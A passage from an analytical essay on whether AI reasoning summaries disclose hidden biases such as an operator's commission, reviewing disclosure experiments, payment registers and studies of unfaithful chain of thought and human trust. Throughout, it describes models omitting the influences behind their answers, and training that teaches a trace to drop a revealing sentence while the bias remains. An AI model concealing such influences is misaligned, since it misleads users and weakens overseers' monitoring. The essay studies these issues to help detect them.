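9. One clear recommendation is easier to use than a list.
10. I'll recommend the £230 flight and mention the time saved.

An accurate summary could keep the sixth line:

> I compared two non-stop flights on price, duration and baggage. The operator earns a commission on the £230 flight and asked me to favour that airline. That flight is also 20 minutes shorter, so I recommended it.

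Another summary, equally fluent, could drop it:

> I compared two non-stop flights on price, duration and baggage. Both leave in the morning and include a cabin bag. The £230 flight is 20 minutes shorter, so I recommended it.

Only the second summary hides the questionable basis for the recommendation, but someone who scored both for accuracy, readability and the number of points covered might rate them equally. Every statement in the second is true, and it covers about as many lines of the trace as the first.

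A summariser could leave out the commission even if it had no bias towards hiding commissions. The sixth line is one of ten, and most of the others are about the flights, so a summariser that looks for the main topic could reasonably treat the commission as a side issue. But the line is important because the assistant would have recommended the £120 flight without the commission, whereas it would have made the same choice if neither fare had included a bag. A summariser can't reliably infer this from the text alone.

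Summaries can also keep a mention in a weaker form. "I considered the operator's preferences" is accurate, but few travellers would realise it refers to a payment. Counting it as a full disclosure would overstate s, and the failure would then show up as a low n.

### How to measure what summaries omit

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but its guide gives no figure for how often they do. A brief search turned up no published comparison of commercial summaries with their traces, apart from research on extracting hidden traces, though one may exist. A provider could measure s fairly easily because it has both texts.

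The audit could start with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the operator's instructions include the commission. The auditors would run each version many times and keep the requests for which the model almost always recommends the expensive flight with the commission and almost never without it. Repeated runs would make them more confident than Young could be that the commission caused any given recommendation.

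For each biased answer, the auditors would save the full trace and the summary exactly as a developer receives it. One group of raters would mark whether each trace mentions the commission. Another group, who had not seen the traces, would mark whether each summary mentions it clearly, vaguely or not at all. Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces mention the commission (f = 0.6), and 420 of the 600 matching summaries mention it clearly (s = 0.7). The margin of error for s would be about four percentage points, or more if repeated runs of the same request gave similar results.

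A low s would not prove that the summariser omits commissions in particular, because it shortens everything. The auditors should therefore include a harmless instruction that also decides the choice, such as a request to favour flights with free cabin bags. If summaries kept 70% of the mentions of baggage but only 30% of the mentions of commissions, shortening alone would be a poor explanation. The auditors could also compare short traces with long ones, early mentions with late ones, and requests with and without tools. They should count answers without a summary separately.

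Outside auditors could run the same audit inside the provider's systems and publish only the totals, which would keep the traces away from competitors. Anthropic's responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and OpenAI offers something similar, so the auditors could also collect responses through an ordinary account, choose some at random and ask the provider to decrypt the reasoning. The provider could not prepare those summaries for the audit, but the auditors would still have to trust that the decrypted text was complete.

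Researchers can plant an influence and count how many summaries mention it without any help from the provider. In the example, they would find 420 mentions in 1,000 biased answers, so f·s = 0.42. The condition for protection uses only this product, so they could judge how much the summaries could help readers without seeing the traces. They would need the traces to find out what to fix, because if f is low, the company has to change how it trains the model, but if s is low, it may only have to change the summariser's instructions.

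## Does having to disclose change what advisers and models do?

Disclosure can protect people who never read it, because some advisers would rather turn down a conflict of interest than admit to having one. This happened in experiments that gave advisers the choice. Public registers of drug companies' payments to doctors seem to have had a similar but weaker effect, mostly on small payments. Models have responded less well. Telling them to report outside influences made them mention more of these influences, but may also have made them easier to mislead.

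The condition for protection takes the bias in the advice as given. To allow for a change, let b be the bias with disclosure divided by the bias without it. The condition then becomes:

b(1 + t)(1 − f·s·n·d) < 1

In the earlier invented example, where a panel left travellers very slightly worse off, the terms after b multiply to 1.001. If the panel had also led the operator to remove a tenth of the bias, b would have been 0.9 and the harm about 10% lower than with no panel.

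### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments with the same task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. Estimators saw only nine of the dots, read the adviser's suggestion and earned $5 if their estimate was within 10 of the true number.

In one experiment, the 97 advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. Disclosure made the advice more biased, as it had with the jars of coins. Advice was 92 dots too high on average when advisers had to disclose how they earned their money and 29 too high when they did not, which makes b about 3.2.

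In the other two experiments, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Only the $10 option created a conflict of interest. In one of these experiments, some advisers could also decide whether to disclose their choice. They knew that if they didn't, the researchers would tell the estimator that they had chosen not to disclose.

| Advisers | Disclosure | Accepted the conflict | Average advice above the true number | Estimators within 10 dots |
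|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 Pittsburgh residents | None | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| | Mandatory | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| 248 university alumni | None | 39% | 57 | 30% |
| | Mandatory | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| | Voluntary | 24% | 32 | 52% |

Mandatory disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who accepted the conflict. On these averages, b was about 0.13 for the Pittsburgh residents and 0.40 for the alumni. Estimators did better because fewer advisers had a reason to mislead them. Estimators who still had a conflicted adviser gained little from being told about the conflict. Among the alumni who accepted the conflict, advice was 144 dots too high without disclosure and 146 with mandatory disclosure.

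Most of the advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave an ethical reason. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, but the Pittsburgh residents who refused did earn less, averaging $1.79 compared with $3.33 for those who accepted.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, probably because silence was so conspicuous. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict said so, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed it. Silence is usually easier to miss. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without being shown to critics first earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't suspect that the studio has something to hide. A reasoning summary that omits a commission is even harder to suspect, since it looks just like the summary of a recommendation made without one.

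### Public registers of payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies in the United States to report what they give to doctors. The government has published the figures on its Open Payments website since September 2014. Several states already had their own disclosure laws, so researchers can compare places where disclosure began at different times.

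One of the strictest of these laws took effect in Massachusetts in 2009. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* describes a study by Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin, who compared more than 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states. They estimate that the law led the Massachusetts doctors to write 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed drugs over two years. But the doctors who received the most from companies, and who prescribed more of these drugs than average, did not change their prescribing significantly. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties along state borders and also found that prescriptions fell, in this case for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

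Disclosure may not account for all of the Massachusetts law's effect, because the law also banned gifts and required companies to adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and carry out yearly audits. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, argue that the law worked because it was comprehensive and the state enforced it, while weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia had negligible effects. Their evidence is indirect. When federal disclosure began, travel payments fell 44% more in Maryland, which had no earlier law, than in Massachusetts, so they infer that Massachusetts had already achieved that reduction. The same calculation for Minnesota gives a larger figure, about 51%, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is weak evidence that Minnesota's law did nothing.

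Making payments public seems to affect them more than requiring companies to report them. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) studied $316 million in payments to doctors from 12 companies between 2009 and 2011. In states that made such payments public, payments were lower among doctors who accepted less than $100 and higher among those who accepted more. In states that collected reports but kept them confidential, payments looked no different from those in states with no law. The paper suggests that publicity makes doctors reluctant to accept money, so companies have to offer more, which is worthwhile only for the doctors who help them most. States choose their own laws, so other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

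A reasoning trace that only the provider can read is like a confidential register. The provider may learn that its model favours an airline, but the operator that asked for this bias does not risk public embarrassment.

Federal disclosure had modest effects. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. In the neighbouring states, the number of doctors accepting meals from four large drug companies fell by almost 890 a year per state, relative to the state that already had a law. Travel payments did not change significantly in the main analysis.

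Prescribing changed even less when the register added nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2021. In *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the generic share of these clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', an increase the researchers consider too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of the clinicians' prescriptions, so the share had little room to rise.

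Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, report that heavier prescribers continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees. Drug companies could also use the register to see what their rivals were paying each doctor, and they seemed to move money towards the doctors most loyal to them (Medical Xpress, 2019). If reasoning summaries named sponsors, airlines could likewise use them to find out which rivals were paying for recommendations.

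Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters more strongly when a payment is more tempting, because such a payment also does more damage to a doctor's reputation. The registers only partly support this. Small payments became less common but the largest ones mostly continued, so the damage apparently did not increase as much as the temptation. A travel company might likewise give up a £2 commission to avoid an awkward sentence in the summary, but keep a £50 one.

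### What happens when models have to report hints?

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether instructions could make models disclose more. The study ran 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025, using multiple-choice questions from a broad academic test. Nearly all the questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer. In the main test, the hint was either a tag marking that answer as verified or a statement that a usually correct user believed it.

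Mehta told every model to think step by step, using three versions of the instructions. In some trials, Mehta also told the model that researchers were monitoring and logging its reasoning. In others, Mehta told it to check the question for hints, state what it found and state whether it would follow or ignore them. A later test of 660 trials measured how these instructions affected the answers.

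| | Step by step only | Plus notice of monitoring | Plus instruction to report hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, main test | 20.7% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Mentioned the hint, later test | 51.4% | 45.9% | 86.4% |
| Answered correctly, later test | 43.6% | 44.1% | 27.7% |
| Chose the hinted answer, later test | 29.5% | 35.0% | 53.2% |

Telling models they were being monitored made no significant difference to how often they mentioned hints in the main test. In another test, the rate rose from 33.2% to at most 39.5% with stronger wordings, such as a warning that reviewers would flag hidden influences. With about 220 trials for each wording, that difference could easily be due to chance.

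The instruction to report hints had a large effect, but it also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models choose the hinted answer 23.7 points more often. When Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, models still appeared to report one in 68.2% of 220 trials, so users could learn little from such a report about whether a hint was present.

Mehta's method of counting mentions makes both the 100% and the 68.2% doubtful. A program searched each response for words and phrases such as "hint", "tag", "notice" and "note that", and nobody checked its results by hand. A model that obeyed the instruction and replied that it could see no hints would probably count as having reported one. Some of the false reports may therefore be correct denials, and the 100% may partly reflect models repeating words from the instruction.

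The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it does not estimate f. In one such trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. The tag had not biased the answer, so there was nothing to disclose. Across the whole main test, models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of them (70%), but this includes the trials in which they had to report it.

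In the main-test trials without the reporting instruction, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time when Mehta asked them afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left it out. That conclusion is too strong. The question itself suggested that there was a hint, as Mehta partly acknowledges, and a model that disregards a hint has no obvious reason to discuss it.

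The fall in accuracy is uncertain because the models may not have answered the same questions under each instruction. The hints were also artificial, and a model might respond very differently to an operator's request than to a tag that looks like a leaked answer key.

### Why an instruction to disclose could make bias worse

If the increase in hinted answers is real, b was about 1.8, because models followed the hint 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%. At the rates in the later test, and with no change in trust, extra mentions would offset this only if readers removed about 77% of the bias whenever the model mentioned it. Estimators in the coin and house experiments removed about half. The comparison is rough because Mehta's rates of mention include answers that the hint did not affect.

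The outcome resembles what happened when human advisers disclosed an unavoidable conflict of interest, but the cause may be quite different. Mehta's models had no evident incentive for strategic exaggeration or moral licensing, because they gained nothing from a wrong answer and no reader was going to discount their answers.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction drew attention to the hint. A model that has to describe a hint before answering adds that description to the text it uses to generate every later word. The instruction also required models to state whether they would follow or ignore the hint, which could have suggested that following it was reasonable.

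Researchers could test this by asking for the report only after the model has answered, without warning it first. If attention to the hint is the cause, the increase should mostly disappear. They could also tell the model before it answers that it will have to report influences, without listing the kinds to look for. If the increase returned, expecting to disclose would be a more plausible cause.

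### Training the reasoning to look good

A developer could try to train a model to disclose habitually, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Suppose raters give higher scores to reasoning that seems fair and helpful. A trace that mentions the commission gets a low score, which would rise if the model stopped favouring the airline or if it stopped writing that sentence. If other parts of the training reward following the operator's instructions, leaving out the sentence is the easier change. The trace then looks better but contains less information, because f has fallen and the bias remains.

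*Emergent Unfaithfulness* examined how one model, Tulu-3 70B, summarised documents before and after preference training, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. The documents contained claims that conflicted with the model's safety training. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Summaries that only hedged the claim, which might have alerted a reader, rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. The results show that preference training can make a model change a claim without alerting readers. Because the study tested document summaries and not reasoning traces, it does not show how often this happens in traces.

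OpenAI hides its raw traces partly to keep them free of this pressure, but the pressure can move to the summariser. If a company adjusts its summaries until customers like them, a sentence about a commission may stay in the trace but be left out of the panel, which lowers s instead of f.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening in the frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

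### Would a developer remove a bias that its summaries reveal?

A company has a financial reason to remove a bias if being found out costs more than the bias earns. Let G be the operator's average gain from biasing a recommendation, and L its loss each time a traveller notices. Removing the bias pays only if:

f·s·n·L > G

In the earlier invented example, 15 out of 100 travellers notice the commission, so L would have to be almost seven times G. A traveller who books elsewhere once probably doesn't cost that much, though one who never comes back might.

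The operator also has a cheaper option, which is to keep the commission and either remove the sentence or switch off the panel. Then f·s·n is zero, so the loss per traveller doesn't matter, however large it is.

The model's provider doesn't earn the commission, so its incentives are different. It may want a reputation for honest summaries, but the operators are its customers, and some of them would prefer a summariser that leaves out payments. The provider could require operators to display any mention of payment, but it might lose business to a provider that doesn't.

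Developers have a much stronger incentive to fix a bias they see in summaries when nobody profits from it, such as a tendency to favour whichever flight is listed first. The incentive is less clear for a bias towards agreeing with users. Mehta compared seven kinds of hint and found that models most often followed the one about what a user believed (45.5% of the time). Users may enjoy this agreement, so a developer that removed the bias could lose some of them.

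Outsiders can influence an operator's decision about taking commissions even if most travellers never open the panel. A researcher or journalist who finds a pattern of sponsored recommendations can alert everyone at once, much as the Merrill Lynch scandal alerted small investors. An operator that takes no commissions could also advertise that fact, as every adviser who had refused the conflict did when disclosure was voluntary. This would put pressure on rivals only if travellers believed the claim and someone checked that it was true.

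## How do people judge answers when they can see the model's reasoning?

People who see a summary of an AI's reasoning tend to trust the AI more, but there is little sign that they get better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. The studies are recent, and several are small. Together with the experiments on explanations described earlier, they suggest that people rely roughly 5% to 15% more on answers that look sound when the reasoning is displayed, which gives a first estimate of t. The best available figure for n, the share of biases that readers notice, is about 0.6, but it comes from people who had been asked to look for a problem. Both values are proxies, because the studies planted mistakes rather than commercial biases.

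### The same score with more trust

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test. Each person had to consult an AI chat window beside the problems at least once per problem. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with a short summary of the reasoning. A third saw the full reasoning trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers had picked problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time, and did not tell the participants this. They expected both the summary and the full trace to improve people's scores.

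| Average per person | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries did not change people's scores, but they raised trust by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations (p = 0.011). People in every group greatly overestimated their own scores, even though the researchers offered a small bonus for an exact prediction.

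People's scores could stay level even if their reliance on the AI changed. The AI was right half of the time, so accepting more of its answers, right and wrong alike, would hardly change the total. Fernandes and colleagues do not report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so their experiment shows a rise in trust but gives no value for t.

The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret because it could come from the length of the text, a change of model or an extra step. OpenAI does not release the traces of GPT-5, the model used for the first two groups, so the researchers used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third. Both models solved five of the ten problems, but one may have been more persuasive when it was wrong. The full-trace group also had to press a button to get the answer.

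Participants' descriptions suggest that many had stopped working on the problems themselves. About 35% of the full-trace group said they mainly took the AI's answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only about one in five of the full-trace group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. One participant found the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time, and another asked the AI to shorten them.

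The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both groups used the same model. But after each problem, people who saw reasoning also rated how useful it was and whether it matched the answer. The summary group took 59 minutes on average, against 43 for the answer-only group. Some of the added trust might come from spending longer with the AI and answering questions about its reasoning.

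### Which answers do people accept?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted people's judgements of right and wrong answers separately. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

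The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, the second saw a summary of the model's reasoning trace in fewer than 250 words, and the third saw the whole trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote after the answer was produced. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave reasons why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

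| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These rates give little support to Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Readers of a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and readers of a full trace accepted almost exactly as many. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Traces and one-sided arguments clearly raised acceptance of right answers, as a good explanation should.

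The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest without any explanation (47.3%) and lower with a summary (43.6%) or a full trace (41.9%). The paper attributes the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other four groups should have known about as little.

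The study is too small to show whether summaries increase over-reliance. All its significance tests compare the two-sided explanation with another condition. People who saw arguments on both sides judged answers more accurately than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favour (p = 0.017). No test compares a summary or a trace with no explanation. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that a summary could change the acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a 17-percentage-point decrease to an 11-point increase.

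Showing people arguments on both sides gave the most promising result. This group accepted the fewest wrong answers, and accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. The paper calls this the only display that improved both measures, but the summary also improved both, by smaller amounts. The evidence for the advantage of showing both sides is also weaker than it looks from the p-value. In a simpler comparison with the no-explanation group, accuracy was 7.3 points higher, with a margin of error running from 2.6 points lower to 17.0 points higher.

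A case against the £230 flight would almost certainly include its price, so a two-sided explanation could help the traveller to Lisbon even if the model never mentioned the commission. But a model asked to argue against a correct answer still has to produce objections. For one correctly solved integral, the case against listed mistakes somebody might have made. Objections like these could put a traveller off a good flight, although the participants mostly were not put off right answers.

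### When people know something the AI does not

Readers sometimes know about a defect in the advice before they see the reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied how well 752 people used such knowledge when deciding whether to hire imaginary candidates. The researchers had rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined the correct decision. Participants learned how the ratings related to the outcome from ten past cases. For each new candidate, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Both decisions earned money if they were correct.

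In the first 20 rounds, neither the participants nor the AI knew the candidate's personality fit. In the next 20, the participants could see it, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others watched its reasoning appear word by word, in either a brief or an extensive version.

| Final decisions that matched the AI's | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
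|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Only the participants knew it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Participants discounted the AI's advice once they knew what it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning discounted it less. Agreement fell by 11.5 percentage points without reasoning and by 8.7 with brief reasoning, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Showing brief reasoning therefore removed about a quarter of the discount. This lost discounting counts towards t in the condition for protection. In the second set of rounds, agreement was about 5% higher in relative terms with brief reasoning than without it.

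Knowing the personality ratings improved decisions in all three groups, by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 for those who saw the extensive one. Chen and colleagues take the smaller gains as a sign that the AI's reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. That is probably partly right, but people who saw reasoning had also done slightly better in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge and agreeing with it helped, so they had less room to improve.

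These participants were in a better position than most chatbot users because they knew exactly what the AI had missed, had that information in front of them, and had already committed to a decision. A traveller who knows that a booking assistant earns commissions has a vaguer reason for doubt, and a tidy comparison of fares and durations might weaken that doubt more easily.

### Noticing that something is wrong

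Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice flaws in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture and a short description of a moral situation, along with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had removed an important step from some versions of the reasoning and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

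| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Some people reported an error when there was none, so the raw figures overstate how many people noticed the flaws. If 15.5% of people would report an error whatever they read, the shares who noticed the flaw are closer to 63% for contradictions, 60% for invented details and 28% for missing steps.

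The first two of these are the best guide to n, because they concern something on the page, as a mention of a commission would be. They are probably too high for everyday use, because the question told people to look for an error and each person had only one short piece of reasoning to read. But a plain sentence about money may be easier to notice than a flaw in a moral argument.

About a quarter of people noticed when a step was missing, so in cases of laundering it may be slightly too pessimistic to treat readers as having nothing to notice. But these people had the picture and the description to check the reasoning against. Nothing in a comparison of two flights would lead a traveller to expect a line about the airline's payments. Park and colleagues also point out that some readers may have noticed the gap but not considered it an error, because the missing step seemed too obvious to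 state.

People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the AI about as much (3.12 on average) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who reported the flaw trusted it less (1.99). The researchers did not control who noticed, so this comparison cannot show that noticing lowered trust. Someone who already disliked the verdict may have read the reasoning more critically. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error (40.5%, against 47.0% with neutral wording) but did not change how much they trusted the AI.

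People may prefer one format of reasoning but find mistakes more easily in another. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. The most popular format, in which the model sets out a plan and then carries it out, got 26% of the votes, and plain step-by-step reasoning got 22%. But people found the exact location of a planted error in 95.5% of the faulty plain versions and only 57.1% of the faulty planned ones. They also wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct plain versions, compared with 19.2% of the correct planned ones.

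These differences need confirming. The results section has no significance tests, and each person judged each format only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms amounts to about three people. The figures for locating errors also include factual questions for some formats but not others. The figures do show that detection rates can be very high when people know there may be an error, the text is short, and the error is a wrong sum or a false premise.

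### Do the steps that look important matter?

Even an attentive reader may misjudge which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this using reasoning traces about simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, they counted the removed sentence as having influenced the original. They then showed 80 people a sentence from a trace and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it.

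Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than half of the questions right, and neither a technical education nor regular use of AI made a difference. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants agreed on how the reasoning fit together, but the answer they agreed on was right only 40% of the time.

The test is severe and may exaggerate the problem. In an example in the paper, the influential sentence is the model's proposal to break the problem down step by step. Removing it changed what the model wrote next, but the model could easily have stated the same facts a sentence later and reached the same total. A reader looking for the facts behind a conclusion would reasonably have skipped that sentence. For someone checking advice, a sentence's influence on the final answer matters much more than its influence on the next sentence.

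Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the influence on the final answer. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, before the step)

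In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error and should check. The first sentence left the probability of its final answer unchanged. The second led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. For a small model working on mathematics, only around 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

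The researchers then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text. The best of them did better than chance, but their score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on reasoning that led to a right answer.

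These judges were machines, so the results aren't direct evidence about human readers, but they support the earlier point that a summariser can't reliably tell from the text alone which lines determined the answer.

The same paper also tested the model on accounts of moral disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong, with and without an added hint that the author was not. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the answer, but 15% did when the hint was included. The model had usually settled on an answer before it began to reason, and nothing it wrote afterwards, including any mention of the hint, changed it much.

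This finding comes from a small model and a blunt hint, but it fits the results from the probes described earlier, which could often predict whether a model would use a hint before it wrote anything. If commissions work the same way, the trace would often contain no point at which the assistant chose the more expensive flight. The sentence about the commission would still be worth reading for a traveller because it reveals a motive, even though deleting it would not change the recommendation.

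### Why visible reasoning raises trust

Some of the added trust may be deserved. In the exam study, people judged answers a little more accurately with every kind of explanation than with none, so the text probably gave them some real information. But trust also rose among people who solved logic problems with summaries, even though their scores did not improve.

Visible reasoning may persuade people partly because it is fluent. Text that is easy to follow can make readers feel they have understood the problem, and they may take this feeling as evidence that the answer is right. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who saw reasoning rated the AI as more interesting and exciting, and that people who gave it higher ratings overestimated their own scores by more. After the researchers controlled for these ratings, trust no longer clearly predicted overestimation. They conclude that something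 like fluency is involved. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not vary how fluent the text was. People also rated the AI after the last problem, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

Palod and colleagues found a similar link between feeling informed and accepting an answer. People accepted the answer 77.3% of the time when they said a summary had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 25.0% of the time when they said it had not. Yet their judgements were about equally accurate in both cases (57.0% and 58.3%). People also rated the one-sided arguments as the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, at 83.0%, although another model had written them afterwards. The raw traces, which the model had actually used, came last at 56.5%.

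Another possible reason is apparent effort, since a long chain of steps makes the AI seem to have worked hard. If this were the main cause, more reasoning should produce more trust, but in these experiments it did not. Full traces and summaries of logic problems received almost the same ratings, and extensive reasoning about job candidates raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did. Participants who saw no reasoning about the candidates also knew that the AI was "thinking", so that knowledge alone did not produce the full effect. A short text might still suggest as much effort as a long one, particularly when it appears word by word.

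The mere presence of an explanation may also affect trust. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content, which psychologists call placebic explanations, still affected how much people trusted a system. This would explain why many people working on the logic problems accepted the AI's answers without examining the reasoning and still gave it higher ratings. It would also fit the comments about source links in the factual-question experiment.

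If showing the reasoning raises trust because readers check it and find it good, a summary that mentions a commission should raise trust less than one that doesn't. If trust rises because there is a panel beside the answer, a more honest summary gives attentive readers a reason to discount the answer but doesn't reduce everyone else's added trust. In that case, increasing f and s would not change t.

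### Mistakes are easier to find than biases

None of these seven studies gave people an answer biased by a hidden interest and compared those who saw the reasoning with those who did not. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere. The hiring study comes closest, because its AI had a defect that made its advice worse. But the participants knew about the defect, and it did not bias the recommendations in anyone's favour.

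A wrong answer to an exam problem has to come from a mistake somewhere, and readers may well be able to see it in the reasoning. If the third step looks suspicious, they have a good reason to reject the conclusion. A biased answer can be questionable without containing such a mistake. The case for the £230 flight, for example, contains only a questionable judgement about how much 20 minutes is worth.

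For this reason, people who read a rationale without being told about the commission are in much the same position as people who read the reasoning behind a right answer, so acceptance of right answers is a better guide to t for laundered advice than acceptance of wrong ones. In the exam study, acceptance of right answers rose by about 9% with a summary and 24% with a full trace, though the 9% rise could easily be due to chance. In the two earlier experiments, explanations raised it by 16% for factual questions and 14% for used cars. The increase in the hiring study was about 5%, among people who already had reason for doubt.

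We can use these figures instead of invented numbers in the condition for protection. Let n be 0.6, from the figures on visible flaws in moral arguments, and let d be 0.5, from the figures on coins and houses. The table gives the share of biased answers whose summaries must mention the bias (f·s) for the display to do more good than harm.

| Rise in reliance (t) | If 60% of readers notice a mention | If 20% notice |
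|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 48% |
| 15% | 43% | More than 100%, so no summary could protect them |

The second column of results is included because most users have not been asked to look for anything. Many will skim the panel, and some will never open it. Those who never open it may also be less affected by it. If so, a low n would come with a lower t, and the bottom right result would be too pessimistic.

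Other features of these studies make their participants more watchful than ordinary users. The AI was wrong half the time in both the logic and the exam experiments, while people who use a good assistant every day rarely see it make a mistake and may stop checking. The exam participants also knew that each misjudgement would cost them 25 cents. A traveller who overpays by £110 loses far more, but has no reason to suspect it and may never learn that there was a cheaper flight.

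Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by recommending the £230 flight to everyone and dividing people at random into three groups. The first would see no panel, the second a panel that compares price and duration, and the third the same panel with a sentence about the commission. The second group would see no disclosed bias to discount, so dividing its bookings by the first group's would give 1 + t directly. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much people discount the recommendation when the summary mentions the commission, an effect that combines n and d. Some participants should get a recommendation for a flight that really is the best, to check whether the sentence about the commission also drives people away from good advice.

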